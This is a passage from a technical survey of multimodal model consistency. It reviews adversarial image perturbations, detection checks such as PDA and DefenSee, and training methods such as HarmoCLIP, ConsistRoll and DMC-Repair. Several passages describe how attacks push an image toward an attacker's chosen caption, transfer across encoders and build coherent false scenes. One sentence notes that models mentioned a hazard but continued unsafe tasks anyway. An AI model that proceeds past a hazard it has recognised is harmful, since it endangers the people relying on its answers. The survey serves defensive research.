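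Fares and colleagues tried to detect altered images by using CLIP to compare each image directly with its caption, but this classified only 51% to 62% of images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP's weakness with word order may have contributed, as they suggest. But some of the attacks moved the image towards the attacker's chosen text in an embedding space similar to CLIP's, so the false caption may well have matched the altered image in CLIP too.

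PDA has the same limit. If a perturbation changes only the answer to "What animal is this?", questions about ears, fur and legs can expose the error. If it makes the whole scene resemble a boat, the answers to these simple questions will also fit a boat, and the vote will favor the wrong answer. Under the region-level attack, 54% of GPT-4o's descriptions included more than half of the intended picture's keywords, so perturbations can already create fairly coherent false scenes.

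The second reading therefore needs to fail on different inputs from the first, which is hard to ensure when attacks transfer between encoders. Encoders with different designs and training data should help, but developers would have to test them against attacks built to fool all of them at once.

Even a fully independent second reading of an unaltered image can't reveal harm that arises only when the image is combined with the request, as when the photograph of spoiled food is sent with a question about serving it. The caption, the redrawn picture and the answers to PDA's simple questions would all be consistent. DefenSee could catch this case only because it also has the model judge whether the image and the request are harmful together.

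## Training and architecture meant to enforce consistency

Run-time checks leave the model unchanged, so they can only catch its mistakes or override them by majority vote. Developers can also try to make the model more consistent by adding terms to its training loss, rewarding answers that agree, or changing how the network combines image and text. These methods target different kinds of consistency, and improving one kind often doesn't improve the others.

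### A loss for regions beside the loss for whole images

CLIP's loss compares whole images with whole captions, so it never asks which part of a picture a word describes. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmoCLIP*, add that question by applying the same contrastive formula at both scales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s(v_i,t_j)/\tau)} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{region}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s(r_i,l_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s(r_i,l_j)/\tau)}$$

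The loss on the left is CLIP's usual one for image embeddings v and caption embeddings t, where s is cosine similarity. In the loss on the right, r_i represents a box inside the image, and l_i is the text encoder's internal state for the word that names the object in the box. Each loss also has the usual symmetric term, which starts from the text instead of the image.

The boxes and names come from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs in which people have marked the objects. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, the whole-image loss trains the model to score the photograph's caption higher than the other captions in the batch. The region loss trains it to match the dog's box with "dog" rather than with the words from other pairs.

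The region loss does not train the model to represent arrangement, because a caption that swaps the dog and the bicycle still contains a word for every box. It also penalizes some correct matches. A batch of 50 pairs will often include two dogs, and the loss then counts the second "dog" as a wrong answer for the first dog's box.

### Local detail at the expense of global agreement

Earlier attempts to improve how CLIP represents local detail made it worse at matching whole images with captions. CLIPSelf, for example, trains the representation of each region to resemble an image embedding from CLIP itself. In Zeng's comparison, CLIPSelf correctly named the object in a box 43.7% of the time, compared with 30.6% for EVA-CLIP, a standard CLIP-type model. But it ranked the right caption first for only 18.8% of COCO photographs, compared with 57.3% for EVA-CLIP.

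Zeng and colleagues attribute this trade-off to CLIPSelf's indirect way of aligning regions with words. CLIPSelf moves the region embedding towards the image embedding and relies on CLIP's existing match between images and captions to link regions to words. They argue that this pulls region and whole-image embeddings too close together and distorts the whole-image embeddings, which captions have to match. The region-word loss is meant to align regions with words directly.

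HarmoCLIP also keeps an older kind of loss term, which pulls each region's embedding towards the one a frozen copy of CLIP gives the same region when it is cropped into a separate image. The table shows what each loss contributed, in percent.

| Losses used in further training | Object in box named correctly | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 57.3 |
| Whole-image | 37.4 | 62.9 |
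| Whole-image and region-word | 35.5 | 70.1 |
| Whole-image and region-crop | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| All three | 42.3 | 68.2 |

The trade-off appears in the fourth row, where the region-crop term adds 6.9 points on boxes but lowers the score on captions by 5.1. Surprisingly, the region-word loss, which was meant to supply local detail, slightly lowers accuracy on boxes and mainly improves the matching of whole images. The combination works because each term offsets the drop caused by the other.

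The explanation for CLIPSelf's collapse is less certain. Its score for captions was 38.5 points below EVA-CLIP's, whereas the region-crop term lowered HarmoCLIP's score by only 5.1 points with the whole-image loss still active. Training without that loss may therefore do more harm than the indirect route. Zeng's team restored much of CLIPSelf's retrieval with one round of region-word training, which raised its score for finding a photograph by its caption from 16.1% to 46.1%. They don't report whether a round of ordinary whole-image training would have done the same.

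HarmoCLIP also had an advantage on COCO because it was trained on other photographs and captions from the same collection. On Flickr30K, a fairer test, it ranked the right caption first 90.8% of the time, compared with 85.7% for EVA-CLIP and 90.7% for FG-CLIP, which learned from much more data.

### Sets of regions and phrases

Many phrases, such as "a dog sitting on a red chair", describe several regions of an image at once. Kawamura and colleagues' PowerCLIP therefore compares phrases with sets of regions. It uses a grammar parser to break the caption into nested phrases, and takes ten regions from the image, either at random or from a segmentation model. It then looks for the best-fitting set of regions for each phrase and the best-fitting phrase for each set. Training requires an image to score higher with its own caption than with any other caption in the batch, by a fixed margin.

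Ten regions form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, and the number doubles with each further region. A simple identity avoids most of this work. The embedding of a set is the sum of its regions' embeddings, so a set's score for a phrase is the sum of the scores q_m of its regions. The best set A is then every region with a positive score:

$$\max_{A} \sum_{m \in A} q_m = \sum_{m} \max(q_m, 0)$$

Ten small calculations replace 1,024. The search in the other direction has no such exact shortcut, but Kawamura's team found an approximation that they can make as accurate as they like.

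The same identity shows what the method can and can't learn about binding. Suppose a picture has two regions, a red cube and a blue sphere, and a phrase's score for a region is the sum of its words' scores. If a fitting word scores 1 and any other word scores 0, "red cube" gets 2 from the first region and 0 from the second, while "blue cube" gets 1 from each, so both phrases total 2. If a wrong word scores −1 instead, "red cube" still gets 2, but "blue cube" gets 0 from both regions. The sets can therefore catch swapped colours, but only if training makes wrong words lower a phrase's score for a region. Swapped roles are harder to catch because, in a picture of a dog chasing a cat, "chases a cat" and "chases a dog" can each match an animal in the picture.

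Kawamura's team trained PowerCLIP and CLIP from scratch on the same 12 million captioned images. PowerCLIP averaged 42.2% accuracy over 17 classification tests, compared with 35.1% for CLIP, and ranked the right match first in 47.0% of retrieval tests, compared with 42.7%. On SugarCrepe, PowerCLIP did better than CLIP when the wrong caption swapped attributes (63.1% to 58.7%) but slightly worse when it swapped objects (61.6% to 61.8%). On Winoground, PowerCLIP passed 10.2% of items and CLIP 4.3%, both below the 16.7% expected from random scores.

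When the researchers replaced sets of regions with single regions, or phrases with single words, PowerCLIP's average classification accuracy stayed at 40.8% or higher, so the sets and phrases also do not account for most of the improvement. PowerCLIP takes 1.72 times as long to train as CLIP, but it still outperformed CLIP on ImageNet when CLIP trained for the same amount of time.

### Longer captions

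A short caption gives a model little local detail to learn, whatever the training loss. In FAST-GOAL, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,647 images with machine-written captions averaging 159 words. The method takes regions proposed by an object detector and adds the four quarters and the centre of each image. It then uses CLIP to compare every region with every sentence of the caption, and keeps only the best-matching pair for each image.

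Training matches whole images with whole captions, and selected image regions with the sentences that describe them. A further term averages the patch embeddings inside a region and passes the average through a learned projection, whose output is trained to match the embedding of that region encoded as a separate image. An equivalent term for the text encoder matches a sentence within its caption to the same sentence encoded separately.

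On DCI, a set of images with long human-written descriptions, FAST-GOAL ranked the correct image first for 56.6% of descriptions, compared with 33.4% for CLIP and 48.4% for Long-CLIP, which was trained on about ten times as many captions as FAST-GOAL. FAST-GOAL also improved on CLIP with short captions, from 34.0% to 42.8% on COCO. Its training took one to two hours on four GPUs.

Most of the gain seems to come from the captions rather than the local losses. In a separate experiment on DOCCI, another dataset with long descriptions, CLIP scored 58.5% without further training and 76.0% after further training with only the ordinary whole-image loss. Adding the region-sentence loss raised the score to 78.3%, and then adding the patch term raised it to 79.1%.

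HarmoCLIP and FAST-GOAL both pull regions towards the embeddings of separate crops, but in FAST-GOAL this slightly improved the matching of whole images. The learned projection may be the reason, since it means the patches don't have to become more like a whole-image embedding. If so, HarmoCLIP's trade-off depends on how a method connects regions and whole images, and isn't inherent in learning local detail.

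FAST-GOAL trains on the region and sentence that CLIP already scores as most similar, so training may rarely include the details that CLIP matches least well. Retrieval is also a weak test of arrangement, because the competing descriptions belong to other pictures.

### Why agreement alone is a poor reward

Reinforcement learning of the kind used in SafeGRPO can directly train a model to give consistent answers by rewarding answers that agree, while losses on embeddings do not.

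Suppose a model is asked twice for the dose on a cough syrup label, once from an upright photograph and once from a rotated one. The correct answer is 5 ml. The table compares the average reward per answer under three reward rules.

| The two answers | Agreement only | Accuracy plus agreement | Accuracy plus agreement on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ml and 5 ml | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 ml and 10 ml | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
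| 10 ml and 10 ml | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 ml and 15 ml | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that rewards only agreement scores a model equally for giving the same wrong dose twice and for giving the right dose twice. It scores two matching wrong answers higher than one right and one wrong, so it can train a model to drop a correct answer for consistency.

ConsistRoll uses the rule in the last column. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, give each correct answer a reward of 1 and add a bonus λ, normally 0.5, when the answers to the original and the altered image are both correct. If the model is right with probability p₀ on one version and p₁ on the other, its expected reward is

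$$\frac{p_0 + p_1}{2} + \lambda\, p_0\, p_1$$

The product favours models that are equally accurate on the upright and rotated versions. A model that is right 90% of the time on upright versions and 50% on rotated ones has an expected reward of 0.925, while one that is right 70% of the time on each has 0.945. An ordinary accuracy reward would be the same for both models. The bonus also directs more of the training towards the version the model is worse at, because improving there adds more to the reward when the model is usually right on the other.

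Zou and colleagues tested this on 754 geometry problems. When they rotated the image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B switched between a right and a wrong answer on 135 of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 120, and ConsistRoll lowered it to 94, which is still one problem in eight. A problem the model gets wrong both times counts as stable, so the figures measure reliability, not correctness.

The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 54.9 across a range of benchmarks with ordinary reinforcement learning, 55.4 with rotated images but no bonus, and 57.5 with the bonus. The rotated images alone therefore explain little of the gain. The improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning was 2.6 points at the best bonus size and 1.0 to 1.5 points at the other sizes tested.

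ConsistRoll generates no more answers than the ordinary method, since it splits the same number between the two versions. It works only for changes that leave the answer intact. Rotating an image doesn't change the dose on a label, but it can change which column is on the left. Both versions are images, so the results don't show whether a model treats typed and pictured text alike, although the same reward could be applied to such a pair.

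### Equivalent questions with unreliable answers

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ConVLM, which uses the middle rule in the table. The rule applies to one image and two questions whose answers imply each other. For instance, if the batter in a photograph has hit the ball, the ball should be flying away from the batter. GPT-4.1 wrote such question pairs, with reference answers, for 5,000 photographs.

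Those reference answers are often wrong, sometimes for both questions in a pair. When both are wrong, ConsistRoll's rule would give nothing to a model that answered both questions correctly. Jing and colleagues therefore give 1 for matching the reference answer and 0.5 for answers that agree, whether or not they match the reference.

The drawback is that two consistent wrong answers earn the same total reward as one right and one wrong answer. If the model corrects one answer in a wrong pair, the other answer's reward falls from 0.5 to 0, but the accuracy reward still raises the corrected answer's reward from 0.5 to 1.

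Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was consistent on 41.9% of the pairs in the researchers' benchmark and answered both questions correctly in 33.2%. The full method raised these figures to 69.3% and 64.4%. Training for agreement alone raised them nearly as much, to 67.1% and 61.7%, which seems to contradict the warning about rewarding wrong answers.

The starting model probably explains this. The benchmark counts a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong, and 79% of the consistent pairs were right before training. Rewarding agreement therefore mostly rewarded correct answers. Equivalent questions also often need differently worded answers, such as "yes" and "away", so a model can't always earn the reward by repeating the same answer.

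DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny would be a much worse starting point. It answered consistently on 62.1% of pairs but got both questions right on only 4.4%, so about 93% of its consistent pairs were wrong. Training it for agreement alone could easily make its mistakes more stable.

The experiments don't isolate the value of the agreement reward, because the version labelled as lacking it still has it, at a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. That change lowered consistency by 1.9 points and accuracy by 4.2 points. The choice of training questions mattered far more. With questions from another project, consistency reached only 49.9%. The ConVLM questions were produced in a similar way to the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. On V*Bench, an outside test of finding small details, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 80.2% with the ConVLM questions and to 75.4% with the others.

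### Training on contradictions

A model that gives the same answer to equivalent inputs may still accept a false claim. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions that presuppose something the image doesn't show. One question asks for the colour of the ball in a photograph of a surfing dog, and the desired answer points out that there is no ball.

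The reward is +1 if a language model judges that the answer means the same as a reference answer and −1 otherwise, so repeating the same wrong answer does not increase the reward. The researchers compared this training method with simply instructing the model to check the image and with fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model accepted the false claim, as judged by GPT-4o.

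| Model | No change | Instruction to check | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result for every model, using 1,000 training examples compared with 10,000 for fine-tuning, but it was also the least stable method. InstructBLIP began to produce long, repetitive text during training, its three runs differed widely, and it lost about three-quarters of its score on two general tests. Qwen2-VL-7B kept nearly all of its general ability. Claims about relationships, such as that a cat is on the table when it is on the floor, remained harder than claims about objects.

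Every question in this test contains a false claim, so a model could score well by denying whatever the user says. Qwen2-VL-7B's stable scores on general tests make that unlikely, but they don't measure how often it now rejects true claims. The training also teaches the model to favor the image when it conflicts with the text, which is right for questions about what a photograph shows but not for every conflict.

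### A shortcut that rewards did not remove

A model rewarded for correct answers can still draw them from the wrong input. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) examines this problem in models that accept images, sound and text. If a video shows a cello and the soundtrack is also a cello, a model asked about the sound can answer from the picture and still receive the full reward.

To separate the two sources, Ma and Lin took two clips with different answers to the same question and formed all four combinations of picture and sound. For each combination they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. The sound effect E_A is the average change in this preference when the sound is swapped, and the image effect E_V is the average change when the picture is swapped. For a question about sound, the shortcut index is

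$$\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

The index should be 0. Suppose a model scores "yes" 2 higher than "no" when a clip shows a cello and plays a cello, and "no" 2 higher than "yes" when it shows a trumpet and plays a trumpet. If the two answers score equally in both mixed cases, each effect is 2 and the index is 0.5, even though the model would appear to make no errors on ordinary clips.

The models Ma and Lin tested were close to that case. A released model built on Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.498, and the index stayed near one half through the usual stages of training. Ma and Lin then tried six variants of reinforcement learning, and none of them removed the shortcut. Four used a judge to score the model's description of the input, and the three with full results increased the effect of the image. Rewards for accuracy and format alone strengthened the effect of the image about twice as much as the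 effect of the sound. Adding mixed clips to the reinforcement learning data helped less than a tenth as much as the method that eventually worked.

That method, DMC-Repair, trains on all four combinations and labels each one according to the source named in the question. If the question is about sound, a clip with a visible cello and an audible trumpet is labeled with the trumpet's answer. Each picture then appears equally often with either answer, so the picture alone no longer predicts the label. Training raises the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one until the difference reaches a set margin.

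On held-out test questions, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, and the model's written answers followed the sound on a larger share of conflicting clips, up 13.7 percentage points. The written answers are better evidence than the index, because the index is close to what the training optimises. The training only partly fixed the problem. On the 260 conflicting clips used during development, 84 answers switched towards the sound, but 37 switched away from it.

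Both the contradictions and the labels were necessary. Models trained with one source missing, or trained to report that picture and sound didn't match, had an index about twice that of models trained on the full set. The improvement carried over to another dataset and persisted after later reinforcement learning.

The approach could also apply to images and text, by swapping pictures and passages between examples. But it can't easily teach joint meaning. When a question depends on both sources, neither original answer is known to be right for a mixed clip, so Ma and Lin left those combinations out.

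Sun and colleagues' retraining of Qwen3-VL-8B shows that a simpler kind of paired training works when the same content appears in two formats, at least on familiar material. Using only the model's correct solutions to the typed problems keeps it from copying its mistakes from one format to the other. The result does not establish whether such training transfers to screenshots, contracts or medicine labels.

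### What architecture can contribute

Some designs try to make consistency easier by changing what the language model receives or how it attends to that input. CCRA aligns attention across a model's layers and the regions of an image. This could help a model that detects a relevant region in one layer but gives it little attention in another. But attention can also be aligned on the wrong region, such as the adult row of a dosage table when the question is about a child. And in many of the safety failures described earlier, the model mentioned the hazard but continued with the task anyway, so directing more attention to the right region might not have changed the answer.

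Cutting an image into tiles causes a different problem, the loss of its overall layout. A thumbnail of the whole image shows that layout, but the language model still has to combine it with the tiles, since small print may be legible only in the tiles.

Rendering all text as pixels would give the model typed and pictured questions in the same form. Some inconsistency would remain, since two renderings of a sentence can differ in font, size and resolution, and REST+ found that models change their answers across such versions too. The model would also depend on its image encoder to read every word, including the safety instructions that it now receives as text.

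A more ambitious idea is to handle every modality in one model, ideally trained on all of them from the start. Sharing a language model is not enough to ensure consistency. Ma and Lin tested two model families that accept pictures, sound and text, and both relied on the picture for questions about sound. In Cho and Park's tests, similar models often gave different answers to a sound and a picture with the same content. Guo and colleagues found that attacks with images usually succeeded against the undefended Qwen Omni models they tested.

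Many of these models still attach separately trained encoders to a language model, so they are a weak test of joint training. Evidence from jointly trained models is more limited but suggests the same conclusion. In Li and colleagues' search for refusal neurons, models trained on images and text from the start behaved much like the others. Shared weights make it possible for a model to treat two formats alike, but it still needs training data that favors doing so.

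### Coverage and testing

Apart from SafeGRPO, none of these training methods rewards a model for judging what a harmless image and a harmless request mean together. The published results also cover only ordinary or randomly altered inputs. One variant of ConsistRoll trains with random noise, but random noise does far less harm than a deliberate perturbation of the same size. A model that answers consistently across the versions of an input used in training may still fail on a version that an attacker has searched for.

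| Method | Property targeted | Evidence | Cost | Tested against attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmoCLIP, Zeng and colleagues | Regions match words while whole images match captions | Right Flickr30K caption first: 90.8%, against 85.7% for EVA-CLIP | One graphics processor; boxes marked by people | None reported |
| PowerCLIP, Kawamura and colleagues | Sets of regions match phrases | Classification 42.2%, against 35.1% for CLIP; no gain on object swaps | 1.72 times CLIP's training time | None reported; unusual pictures only |
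| FAST-GOAL, Choi and colleagues | Regions match sentences in long captions | Right DCI image first: 56.6%, against 33.4% for CLIP | One to two hours on four processors | None reported |
| ConsistRoll, Zou and colleagues | Right answer on both versions of an image | Switches between right and wrong: 94 of 754, against 120 | No extra answers to generate | None reported; random noise only |
| ConVLM, Jing and colleagues | Compatible answers to equivalent questions | Both answers right: from 33.2% to 64.4% | Eight processors; questions from GPT-4.1 | None reported |
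| Conflict training, Zhang and colleagues | Rejecting claims that the image contradicts | False claims accepted by Qwen2-VL-7B: from 48.0% to 20.5% | 1,000 examples and a 70-billion-parameter judge; unstable | None reported |
| DMC-Repair, Ma and Lin | Using the source named in the question | Shortcut index: from 0.559 to 0.224 | Three to four hours on four processors | None reported |
| Paired formats, Sun and colleagues | Same answer to typed and pictured problems | Accuracy on pictures: from 30.7% to 92.7% | The model's own correct solutions to typed problems | None reported |
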